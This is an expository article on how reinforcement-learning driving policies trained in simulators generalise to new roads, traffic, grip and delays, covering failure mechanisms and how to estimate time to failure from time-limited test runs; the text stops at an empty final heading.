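# How well reinforcement-learning driving policies generalise beyond their training conditions, and how the training strategy affects it

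## What a learned driving policy is and what counts as a change of conditions

A learned driving policy is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, throttle and braking. Its numerical parameters come from training, not from rules an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. It drives, a scoring rule rewards or penalises the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This requires far more driving and causes far more crashes than anyone could allow on public roads, so nearly all training happens in simulators.

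A simulator needs settings for things that vary in reality, such as traffic speed and density, tyre grip and the habits of other drivers. A policy can drive very well under its training settings but crash soon after one of them changes. Generalisation is the ability to keep driving well after such a change, and much of the research on it concerns which situations to train on.

### One driving task, step by step

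Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, start each driving scenario from a nine-second recording of real traffic, with a road map and up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user's destination is its position at the end of the recording.

Every tenth of a second the policy receives an observation, a list of 1,124 numbers. Eleven describe the vehicle itself, including its speed, its size and the direction of its destination. Another 217 describe the 31 closest road users within 50 metres, and the remaining 896 describe 128 nearby pieces of road. The policy is a neural network with about 650,000 parameters that converts the observation into a probability for each possible action. The simulator then carries out one action, which combines a small movement forwards, a smaller one sideways and a change of heading,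 and replaces the use of pedals and a steering wheel.

The reward is +1 when the vehicle comes within two metres of its destination, −1 when it hits something or leaves the road, and 0 at every other step. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training maximises the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is 0.99 here, so each step of a tenth of a second reduces the value of arriving by one per cent. In the study, the policy trained on the reward alone took an average of 38 steps per episode, and arrival after 38 steps is worth about 0.68. A second policy averaged 64 steps because its training also penalised departures from a small sample of human driving, and arrival after 64 steps is worth about 0.53.

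The reward has no term for speed, but discounting still favours faster driving. If a crash would occur at the step when the vehicle would otherwise have arrived, a 38-step drive has a higher expected return than a perfectly safe 64-step drive as long as the shorter drive's crash risk is below about 11%. A policy can therefore do exactly what its training rewards and still drive with thin safety margins.

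Most studies of driving policies use PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and updating the policy in several passes over that batch. It clips the objective so that an update gains nothing by moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (typically 20%) from its previous value.

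### Training conditions, new conditions and the gap between them

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply a notation that fits driving well. Let c stand for everything that stays fixed during an episode but can differ between episodes: the map, the weather, the road surface, the destination. The training distribution p(c) states how often each condition comes up. Writing R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π under condition c, the aim of training is to find the policy that maximises

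$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\,[R(\pi, c)].$$

How well a policy generalises is then given by R(π, c′), where c′ is a condition that is rare or absent in p(c). An absent condition contributes nothing to J, and a rare one contributes very little. If icy roads make up one training episode in a thousand, a policy can crash in every icy episode and J will barely fall.

The generalisation gap is a policy's performance in the training conditions minus its performance in new ones. It is useful but easy to misread. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random has a gap of about zero because it performs equally badly everywhere, and that the new conditions may be easier than the training conditions. They recommend judging policies mainly by performance in the new conditions, with the gap as a supplement.

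*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. A scenario scores zero if the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. On 1,000 busy scenarios, a PPO policy scored 59 when the surrounding cars ran on a PPO policy, as they had in training, and 37 when they replayed recorded human driving. A simple rule-based planner went from 21 to 12 after the same switch. The planner lost fewer points than the PPO policy but scored lower in both conditions.

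### Four kinds of change

A change in the vehicle or the road surface can make the same command produce a different movement. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave every simulated vehicle its own friction coefficient, between 0.7 and 1.3, and multiplied its steering and acceleration commands by factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The policies did not receive these values as input. Policies trained without the variation in steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in another simulator, CARLA, because they steered too much or too little.

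The road layout can also change. The same policies were trained only on a map of Tartu, an Estonian city, with 436 km of drivable lanes. On CARLA's roads, they sometimes stopped halfway round a tight turn even though they had enough room to finish it. Sisask and colleagues suspect that training had included too few such turns, though they did not test this explanation separately.

The other road users can also behave differently. Simulated traffic usually comes from one of three sources. Recorded vehicles repeat their logged paths whatever the policy does, and may drive into it from behind. Copies of the policy react in whatever way the policy itself has learned. The third source is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following the car in front:

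$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^{*}/s)^{2}\bigr)$$

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* the distance it tries to keep. The car's maximum acceleration is a. It accelerates less as it nears v₀ and brakes when the distance ahead shrinks. It stays in its lane and is entirely predictable. The PPO policy that Distelzweig and colleagues tested caused the fewest collisions when the surrounding cars were driven by PPO and the most when they were replayed.

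Finally, the appearance of the scene can change, for example through rain, darkness or a low sun. This affects a policy that takes camera images as input, but not the policy that takes 1,124 numbers, which receives exact positions. Most of the large-scale studies use exact positions, so they don't show what happens when a real perception system misses a cyclist behind a wall.

Real transfers tend to mix these changes. Going from Tartu to CARLA changed the roads, the car's response, the traffic and the scoring. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations and estimated that 84% occurred when the light changed after the car had already crossed the stop line. Their training penalised touching a red line, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully in the intersection when the light turns red. The violations after the stop line therefore reflect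 the change in scoring rules more than a loss of driving skill.

### Why "harder" needs a stated measure

How difficult a condition is depends on the policy as well as the road, though studies often order conditions from easy to hard as if only the road mattered. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car can corner at up to about 57 km/h if the friction coefficient is 1.3, and up to about 42 km/h if it is 0.7. The two surfaces are equally easy for a policy that corners at 35 km/h, but one that corners at 50 km/h will run wide on the slippery surface.

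The kind of traffic that is hardest for one driving policy can be the easiest for another. In Distelzweig and colleagues' busy scenarios, replacing PPO-driven traffic with replayed human traffic lowered the PPO policy's score by 22 points but raised the score of SMART, a model that imitates recorded human driving, from 34 to 38. Of the eight kinds of traffic tested, replayed traffic gave SMART its highest score and the PPO policy its lowest, though the PPO policy scored only slightly higher in very cautious traffic. SMART probably did well because its training data came from the same collection of recordings as the replayed traffic.

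Calling one level harder than another requires a measure of difficulty. The measure can be a physical setting, such as speed in km/h or vehicles per kilometre. It can also be a property of the scene, though studies may define the same term differently. Cornelisse and colleagues call a scenario interactive if the recorded path of the test vehicle crosses many other paths. Distelzweig and colleagues use a weighted score that also counts braking and swerving near other vehicles, time spent within three seconds of a collision, nearby traffic and distance to the goal.

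Researchers can also define a scenario as hard if a reference driver does badly in it. The test set Test14-Hard uses a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed as the reference, so its scenarios are hard for that planner but not necessarily for another policy.

### Inside and outside the training range

Interpolation means testing a policy inside the range of conditions it was trained on, and extrapolation means testing it outside that range. If a policy was trained at speeds of 30 to 60 km/h and densities of 10 to 30 vehicles per kilometre, a test at 45 km/h and 20 vehicles per kilometre is interpolation. A test at 80 km/h and the same density is extrapolation in speed alone, and a test at 80 km/h and 50 vehicles per kilometre is extrapolation in both speed and density.

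Some test conditions are only partly new because they combine values that each appeared in training but never together. A test at 60 km/h among 30 vehicles per kilometre would be such a case if the fast training episodes all had light traffic and those with dense traffic were all slow. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation when the new combination still lies between combinations that occurred in training. These missing combinations can go unnoticed when a study reports only the lowest and highest value of each setting.

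Zero-shot transfer means using a policy in new conditions without further training there. The policy may still adjust during a drive. If it has a memory, it can in principle infer from the first few seconds of sliding that the road is slippery, and brake earlier from then on.

### Training strategies

A training strategy is a choice of p(c) and of how, if at all, it changes during training. Training at one fixed level uses the same setting in every episode. A random mix, or domain randomisation, draws each situation at random from a wide range, usually with equal probability. With planned stages, a person decides in advance how the conditions will change, for instance by adding vehicles or worsening the weather step by step. With automatic selection, an algorithm estimates how much the current policy could still learn from each scenario and picks those with higher estimates more often. In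 self-play, copies of the policy control the other vehicles, so the traffic changes as the policy improves.

Planned stages and automatic selection are both forms of curriculum. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) describe the random mix as the standard method in fast simulators, but object that many of its episodes use scenarios too easy or too hard for the current policy to learn from. Self-play determines what controls the other cars but does not determine which scenarios come up, so it can be combined with any of the other strategies. Koprulu's team combines it with automatic selection.

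### Simulators, test sets and measures

CARLA renders synthetic towns in photorealistic detail, which makes it slow. MetaDrive generates road networks by algorithm and can also import recorded traffic. GPUDrive does without photorealism, and *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reports that it simulates over a million steps per second. PufferDrive is a newer simulator of the same type. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training at 300,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor.

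The last two speeds are not comparable because the first covers only simulation and the second also includes learning. With learning included, the GPUDrive paper reports 30 million steps per hour, or roughly 8,000 per second.

Two datasets of recorded driving supply most of the realistic test scenarios. nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of driving from four cities and includes a standard test for driving planners. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains over 570 hours from six US cities, in scenarios of about nine seconds. Researchers mostly use these recordings as starting points for closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions affect the situations it faces next.

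Success rate is the share of episodes in which the vehicle reaches its goal, and many studies also require that it does so without colliding or leaving the road. Collision rate is the share of episodes with at least one collision, and an at-fault collision rate leaves out collisions the policy did not cause, such as being hit from behind. Time to failure is how long a policy drives before a defined failure, such as a collision or leaving the road, and distance to failure is how far it drives before one.

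Most studies report only rates, which mean little without the length of the episodes. The human-anchored policy of Cornelisse and colleagues had an at-fault collision rate of 0.7% in episodes that averaged 6.4 seconds. If the risk were even over time, that would be one at-fault collision in about 15 minutes of driving. By contrast, Sisask and colleagues cite more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow, a much larger self-play system, but in that test the policy again shared the road with copies of itself.

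## Why a policy can fail suddenly outside its training conditions

As driving conditions get harder, a policy's failure rate can rise gradually, or it can stay near zero and then jump. Several mechanisms can make a good policy fail, and they don't all produce the same pattern. The jump is easiest to see in a steering problem simple enough to solve by hand.

### A steering rule that works at 10 m/s and fails at 20

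A car is following a straight lane at speed v. Let y be its distance from the lane centre and ψ the angle between the car and the lane. The car sets its steering angle δ by a fixed rule, which corrects both errors in proportion to their size:

$$\delta = -k_1 y - k_2 \psi$$

For small angles, and tyres that don't slide, a car with wheelbase L then moves according to

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = v\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = \frac{v\,\delta}{L}.$$

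This example is not a trained policy, but a learned policy that keeps to its lane must also respond to small errors with small corrections, so it has something like the gains k₁ and k₂, even though nobody chose them.

It helps to measure progress in metres travelled, s = vt, instead of seconds. Speed then cancels out. With primes for derivatives with respect to s, the two equations combine into

$$y'' + \frac{k_2}{L}\,y' + \frac{k_1}{L}\,y = 0.$$

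This is the equation of a damped spring. Both coefficients are positive, so every error dies out at every speed. The car takes the same path back to the centre at 5 m/s as at 50 m/s.

Now suppose the steering responds τ seconds late, because sensing, computing and moving the wheels all take time. The car covers vτ metres in the meantime, so each correction answers an error from vτ metres back:

$$y''(s) + \frac{k_2}{L}\,y'(s - v\tau) + \frac{k_1}{L}\,y(s - v\tau) = 0$$

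Speed and delay now matter only through their product. If vτ is large, the car is still steering left for an error it has already corrected. It overshoots, and then it corrects the overshoot late as well. Exactly at the limit of stability it weaves from side to side forever without the weave growing or shrinking. Substituting such a weave, with ω radians per metre, gives two conditions:

$$\omega^4 = \left(\frac{k_2\,\omega}{L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{k_1}{L}\right)^2, \qquad v\tau = \frac{1}{\omega}\arctan\frac{k_2\,\omega}{k_1}$$

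With L = 2.7 m, k₁ = 0.1 rad/m and k₂ = 1, the solution is ω ≈ 0.383 rad/m and vτ ≈ 3.4 m. For a delay of 0.2 seconds the limit is about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h.

| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | What happens to errors | Time for a 0.1 m weave to reach 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.0 m | halve about every 0.5 s | never |
| 18 m/s | 3.6 m | double about every 3.7 s | 14 s |
| 20 m/s | 4.0 m | double about every 1.1 s | 4.4 s |
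| 25 m/s | 5.0 m | double about every 0.45 s | 1.7 s |

A car that starts 0.1 m off centre and pointing straight ahead takes longer, about six seconds at 20 m/s, because only part of the offset turns into a weave.

The growth rate changes smoothly with speed and passes through zero at the limit, but the outcome changes abruptly. At 17 m/s the car can stay in its lane indefinitely, while at 18 m/s it leaves the lane within 15 seconds. A test that recorded only whether the car stayed in its lane would show a sudden failure between two nearly identical speeds.

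The equations leave out the limits of the tyres. At 20 m/s the car swings from side to side and back every 0.9 seconds, and a 1.5 m weave at that rate would need a sideways acceleration of about 7 g. Ordinary tyres slide at roughly 1 g, so a real car would start to skid when the weave reached 0.2 m. That happens about a second after the weave was 0.1 m, long before the 4.4 seconds are up.

More detailed models show the same kind of limit. In *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming*, Gulisano and Gabiccini (2025) model a car whose tyres lose grip and whose driver reacts after 0.2 seconds. For realistic settings, there is usually a critical speed below which the car returns to straight driving after a small disturbance, though a large one can still throw it off course. At 90 km/h, the car could recover from a smaller range of disturbances if it tended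 to oversteer. In *Safe Lane-Keeping with Feedback Delay*, Vörös, Takács and Orosz (2022) likewise found lane-keeping settings that correct small errors but not large ones. A policy can therefore pass every undisturbed test at a given speed but fail to stay in its lane after one hard swerve.

Delay also causes this failure in real cars. In *Drifting in the Future* (2026), a controller for high-speed drifting kept overshooting and undershooting its target turning rate, both in simulation and on a real vehicle, until the researchers gave it a prediction of where the car would be once the actuators responded. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a learned controller, a small neural network trained to steer towards waypoints in a simulator without delay. At 75 m/s, it lost control in a turn when computation took 0.02 seconds on average, or 1.5 m of travel.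 However, the car was already at its limit of grip, where almost any small error would have had the same effect.

### An input that never varied

The steering rule is easy to fix. Halving both gains raises the limit from 3.4 m to 5.4 m, or 27 m/s, so a policy that observes its speed could steer more gently as it goes faster.

If every training episode runs at 10 m/s, the policy gets no training signal about how its driving should change with speed. Each unit in the first layer of its neural network adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, including speed. Ignoring the other inputs, a speed weight of 0.2 with a constant of −1 gives a total of 1 at 10 m/s, and so does a weight of −0.1 with a constant of 2. Training cannot distinguish the two because they produce identical driving at that speed. At 20 m/s, the first gives 3 and the second gives 0.

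In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on simple linear functions and tested them far outside the training range. The networks did well if the training data varied in every direction, but made much larger errors if one input had stayed constant. Varying the car's speed a little during training doesn't fully solve the problem. Xu and colleagues showed that the outputs of ReLU networks, a common type, soon follow straight lines outside the training range, whereas the right amount of steering doesn't change linearly with speed.

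A policy can fail outside its training conditions without behaving erratically. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as its inputs move further from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without any input. For steering, that guess would probably be near straight ahead, which is harmless on a motorway but takes the car off the road at the first bend.

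How abruptly performance falls also depends on which condition changes. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on a standard simulated pendulum task, then scaled one setting at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its training value. Changing the range of starting angles made no difference. Changing the limit on the pendulum's speed had a sudden effect, with poor results below about 0.7 times the training value and much better ones above it. Making the pendulum longer or shorter hurt performance more gradually. Some of these settings may be impossible for any policy, so a drop in performance is not necessarily a failure to generalise.

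### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar places

A driving mistake changes what the policy observes next, which can lead to further mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error. If the car drifts half a metre too far out, the policy observes the road from a position that was rare in training. Its next command is likely to be worse, and the command after that starts from an even less familiar position.

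*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis of how errors accumulate in a policy that copies an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert visits. If mistakes did not affect which situations came next, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. But one mistake can lead to situations the expert never visited, where the policy may keep erring until the end, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second), the expected number is 0.1 in the first case and up to 10 in the second.

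A policy's total error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, if the policy also trains in the situations its own mistakes create and a good driver could recover from a mistake within a few steps. To train the policy in those situations, Ross and colleagues let it drive while an expert supplied the correct action at every step.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning practises recovering from its own mistakes, because it trains on its own driving. This practice helps only with mistakes like those it made in training. For example, a policy that has practised recovering from wide turns on dry asphalt has not practised recovering from the slides that follow the same turns on ice.

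Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system naturally damps disturbances. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too limited to show which system the imitator is controlling, so any imitator that copies them well will destabilise one of the two.

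If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error. Given this limit, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) changes how the data is collected and how the policy executes its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that spreading the demonstrations widely enough avoids the limit, so that even plain copying works.

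These theorems apply to learners that cannot try actions out, so they don't describe reinforcement learning during training. They come closer to describing a finished policy in new conditions, where it can no longer learn from what happens. Like the steering example, they imply that errors stay too small to notice for a while and then become large within seconds.

### How much a small change in the environment can cost

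The simulation lemma puts a ceiling on the loss when the same policy moves between two slightly different environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Take any state and add up the differences between the two environments' probabilities for each possible next state. Let ε_T be the largest this sum can be, and let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward. If V and V̂ are the policy's expected discounted returns in the two environments, then

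$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The squared term in the denominator reflects compounding: a small difference at each step has many later steps to affect. But the formula counts some of the damage more than once, and Lobel and Parr replace it with the lowest ceiling possible:

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

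With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. Suppose the rewards are identical and the environments diverge with probability 0.001 at each step (ε_T = 0.002). The old upper bound on the loss is then 9.9, and the new one is 9.0. At a probability of 0.01, the bounds are 99 and about 50. At 0.1, the new bound is 91, while the old one is 990, about ten times the highest possible return.

The case that reaches the new ceiling closely resembles a crash. In one environment, the policy collects full reward at every step forever. In the other, each step carries a small chance of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. If that chance is 1% per tenth of a second, the average time to failure is ten seconds. Halving the chance doubles the time, so the curve is steep but has no threshold.

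The lemma is useful when a rare event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, happens slightly more often than in training, but it is nearly useless for a change in grip. In a simulator without randomness, slightly less grip puts the car in a slightly different position every time. The two next states never coincide, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2 and the ceiling is 99 out of 100, however small the change. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, because bounds of this type are already tight, progress has to come from better training objectives rather than finer analysis.

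### Memorising a finite set of levels

A policy can also do well in training without learning general driving skills. If every episode starts at the same place on the same map, the policy can succeed by linking particular actions to particular places.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to measure this, using arcade games. In one game, modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door without being killed. A policy trained on a single level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On four other human-designed levels it averaged −0.37, while random play averaged 0.04. A policy trained on four levels scored above 6.9 on each of them and 1.91 on the fifth.

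Justesen and colleagues then had a program generate a new level for every episode, so the policy had no fixed set to memorise. The policy instead learned to play the kind of level the program produced. After training at the top difficulty setting, it scored 3.56 out of 6.87 on newly generated levels of that difficulty, but −0.62 on one of the human-designed levels.

A policy that has memorised its training maps should perform worse immediately on any new map, even one no harder than the training maps. The steering problem, by contrast, appears on a familiar map as soon as the speed rises. A test that changes both the map and the speed therefore cannot show which of the two caused a failure.

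### Not knowing which environment it is in

Sometimes the policy's observations leave out the condition that changed. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 16 m to stop under full braking if the friction coefficient is 1.3 and 29 m if it is 0.7, the two ends of the range in Sisask and colleagues' training. A policy that cannot observe friction and always brakes 20 m before an obstacle stops in time on the better surface but hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h on the worse one. If it always brakes at 29 m, it is safe on both surfaces but needlessly slow on the better one.

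Benjamins and colleagues proved that if the best action in some situation differs between two conditions, a policy that cannot tell the conditions apart cannot be optimal in both. They also measured the loss in performance in a task where a cart balances a pole. One policy trained on 64 pole lengths without observing the length completed about 40% fewer episodes than separate policies trained on each length. This loss occurred within the training range, and they expect it to grow as the range widens.

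Giving the policy the missing value sometimes helps. A simulated walker moving through fluids of varying thickness learned faster and failed less often when it received the thickness as an input. Giving the pendulum policy the pendulum's length made no meaningful difference on average. How best to build such information into a network is an open problem, according to *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

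Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, extend the argument to cases where the observations contain the full state. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a picture map. In the training zoos it learns to read the maps perfectly, so it stops looking through windows. In a new zoo it misreads some maps, and if it is right less than 95% of the time, looking through the windows would have worked better.

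The map shows where the otters are, but the robot lacks the experience to read every map. More generally, many environments are consistent with what a policy met in training. At test time the policy is in one of them but can't observe which. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" refers to limited knowledge, and a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. They prove that a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time, provided the assumed range of possible environments is right.

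The best policy for the epistemic POMDP can differ greatly from the best policy for the training environments. It may need memory to notice when an approach isn't working and try another. It may also need actions that are not the best choice in any single environment. Similarly, a driver may creep forward at a blind junction, although anyone who knew whether the road was clear would either go or wait. Standard reinforcement learning gives a policy no incentive to learn such caution where training has removed the uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues show that the policy's test return can then be arbitrarily far below the best achievable.

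They demonstrated the effect with pictures of clothing. The policy had to keep guessing what an item was until it was right, and lost a point for each wrong guess. After standard training, it either named a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. Guessing at random after a first mistake did better. Something similar might explain why Sisask and colleagues' cars sometimes stopped halfway round a tight turn. A policy without memory that stops will observe almost the same scene at the next step, so it is likely to stay stopped. They did not test this explanation.

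Under this mechanism, the policy should drive normally in episodes where its first choice is right and fail completely in episodes where that choice is wrong. Its average performance over many episodes can still decline gradually, as wrong first choices become more common.

### Habits fitted to particular drivers

A policy can also come to depend on how other road users behave. Suppose a car joins a lane at 10 m/s in front of another travelling at 15 m/s, and accelerates at 1 m/s². If the car behind brakes at 2 m/s², their speeds match after 1.7 seconds and the gap shrinks by about 4 m. If the car behind doesn't react, their speeds match after five seconds and the gap shrinks by 12.5 m.

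A policy trained among drivers who always brake can safely learn to accept gaps of 8 m. Accepting the same gap causes a collision if the other driver brakes at less than about 0.6 m/s². For any one driver, the outcome changes abruptly at this threshold, but in mixed traffic the collision rate rises gradually with the share of inattentive drivers.

Self-play adds another risk because all the cars learn together. They can settle on a convention that works among copies of the policy but that human drivers don't follow, such as the car on the left always giving way. Distelzweig and colleagues measured a drop in performance when replayed human traffic replaced the copies. This is consistent with the policy relying on such conventions, though replayed cars are also difficult because they never react to anything.

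### Why training only on hard levels can harm driving on easy ones

A policy that can handle the hardest conditions should handle easy ones too only if the hard conditions include the situations found in the easy ones. Dense traffic keeps cars slow, so a policy trained only in dense traffic may never have driven at 100 km/h. On an empty motorway, it would then have to extrapolate to speeds it never reached in training.

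The best actions can also differ between conditions. The halved steering gains that keep the car stable up to 27 m/s are a worse choice in a slow, narrow street, because the car travels farther before correcting an error. With negligible delay, the car reduces an error to about a third over 5 m with the original gains and over about 11 m with the halved gains.

Justesen and colleagues found that training only at the top difficulty can hurt performance on easier levels, but doesn't always. After 60 million steps at the top difficulty, their Zelda policy scored 0.27 on medium levels, below the 0.38 from random play, while a policy trained at medium difficulty scored 3.45. But after 100 million steps, the first policy's score had risen to 3.05. In another game, *Solarfox*, training only at the top difficulty led to good scores on medium levels, about two thirds of the maximum.

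### Would a larger network or longer training solve the problem?

The Zelda result supports the view that some failures only reflect unfinished training. After 40 million more steps, the policy mostly stopped scoring poorly on easier levels, even though none of that extra training used them. More training can help a great deal when the levels keep changing.

Training longer on a fixed set of levels can make a policy worse on new ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained a PPO policy on 50 mazes and tested it on new mazes throughout training. Its test score fell as training went on, and ended below that of the untrained network, which moved at random. They avoided this decline by training several policies on different random subsets of the mazes and penalising them for disagreeing. With 200 training levels, this method beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth.

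Making a network larger does not by itself give it the information it lacks. Xu and colleagues' proof about straight-line continuation assumes an infinitely wide network, and their experiments found the same behaviour at various widths and depths. A network without memory that receives identical observations on dry and icy roads must respond identically to both, whatever its size.

Training across a wide range of speeds, delays, surfaces, maps and kinds of driver can help a policy generalise, because most new conditions will then lie between familiar ones, and a larger network can learn more of the adjustments they require. But the policy can still fail if something that stayed constant in training changes. In the steering example, a policy trained at speeds from 5 to 30 m/s, with its speed among the inputs, would probably learn to steer more gently at high speed, but it would learn this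 for the delays it trained with. If those were all 0.2 seconds, a car with a delay of 0.4 seconds would travel twice as far before each correction took effect, and could become unstable at a speed the policy had driven at thousands of times.

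## Comparisons of how long policies drive before they fail

Errors can take several seconds to build up, so one way to compare two policies is to time how long each drives before failing. But simulated test runs have a time limit, and a good policy often reaches it without failing. Such a run is censored, meaning it shows only that the time to failure is longer than the limit.

### Estimating time to failure from runs with a time limit

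Suppose a policy drives 100 test runs with a limit of 60 seconds. It survives 80 of them and fails in the other 20, after 30 seconds on average. Averaging only the failed runs gives 30 seconds. Averaging all the runs, with 60 seconds for each survivor, gives 54 seconds. Dividing the total driving time by the number of failures gives 270 seconds:

$$\frac{80 \times 60 + 20 \times 30}{20} = \frac{5400}{20} = 270 \text{ s}$$

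The last answer is right if the policy is equally likely to fail in every second of driving. If λ is the failure rate per second, the chance of surviving t seconds is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the likelihood of d failures in a total driving time T is proportional to $\lambda^d e^{-\lambda T}$. This likelihood is largest when λ = d/T, so the best estimate of the mean time to failure, 1/λ, is T/d. The estimate also fits the example well, since a policy with a mean of 270 seconds should survive 80% of its 60-second runs and fail after about 29 seconds on average in the rest.

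The other two averages mostly reflect the time limit. If the policy's mean time to failure rose tenfold to 2,700 seconds, the average over all runs would rise only from 54 to 59 seconds, and the average over failed runs from 29 to 30. The 54-second average is valid as the expected driving time within the first minute, but it is a poor guide to how long the policy would last without a limit.

The precision of T/d depends on the number of failures, not the number of runs. With 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval is about 175 to 440 seconds. If two policies had 20 failures each, their T/d values would have to differ by nearly a factor of two for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

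### When the risk changes during a run

A survival curve plots the share of runs still going after each length of time. Some runs may stop early without failing, for instance because their routes are shorter. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for such data, calculates the failure rate at each moment from only the runs still going. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail in the first 30 seconds, 40 reach their destination at 30 seconds, and 10 of the remaining 50 fail in the next 30 seconds. Estimated survival at 60 seconds is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, whereas counting 20 failures in 100 runs would suggest 80%. The method assumes that the runs that stopped early faced the same risk as those that continued, so the estimate is misleading if the shorter routes are easier.

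If the failure rate is constant, the curve falls by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time, but unstable steering produces a different shape. In the earlier example, a car that started 0.1 m off centre at 20 m/s left its lane after about six seconds. Repeated tests from that starting position would record no failures in five-second runs and a failure in every ten-second run.

The risk of failure can fall over time when the runs mix different conditions. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 runs took place on ice and 80 on dry asphalt, and that the policy always spins on ice but never fails on asphalt. As before, there are 80 survivors and 20 failures after an average of 30 seconds. With a ten-minute limit, a constant failure rate would leave about 11 survivors, but this policy would still have 80. The estimate of 270 seconds doesn't describe its driving on either surface, and only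 separate results for ice and asphalt would reveal the difference.

### Converting success rates into times

If a share p of episodes ends without a failure, each episode lasts T seconds and the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is −T/ln p. When failures are rare, this is close to T/(1 − p). For nine-second scenarios, a success rate of 99% implies about 15 minutes between failures and 99.9% implies about 2.5 hours, so a difference of less than one percentage point in success rate can mean a tenfold difference in time to failure.

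In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by self-play on nine-second scenarios from the Waymo recordings and tested it on 10,000 others. On average, 0.44% of the agents in a scene collided, and the team estimated roughly one crash every 30 minutes. The formula gives 34 minutes, but other definitions of failure give much shorter times for the same policy.

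| What counts as a failure | How often it happens | Implied time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| An agent collides | 0.44% of agents | 34 minutes |
| An agent collides or leaves the road | up to 0.75% of agents | 20 minutes |
| The same, without agents that start within 2 m of their destination | up to 1.1% of agents | 14 minutes |
| Any agent in the scene collides, leaves the road or misses its destination | 9.0% of scenes | 1.6 minutes |

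Even these times are probably too long. Agents disappeared from the scene when they reached their destinations, so many drove for less than nine seconds. The headline figure of 99.8% of agents reaching their destinations also includes some that crashed on the way, because a collision did not end the episode.

Short scenarios also distort the conversion in other ways. Errors that take longer than nine seconds to build up never appear, and some failures happen only because of how a scenario begins. Sisask and colleagues looked at 56 failures of their own policies in scenarios from the same recordings. In 20% of these failures, another vehicle had appeared directly in front of the policy's car or inside it. The conversion counts such failures as if they recurred every few seconds on a long drive, where they would not happen at all.

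### When no run fails

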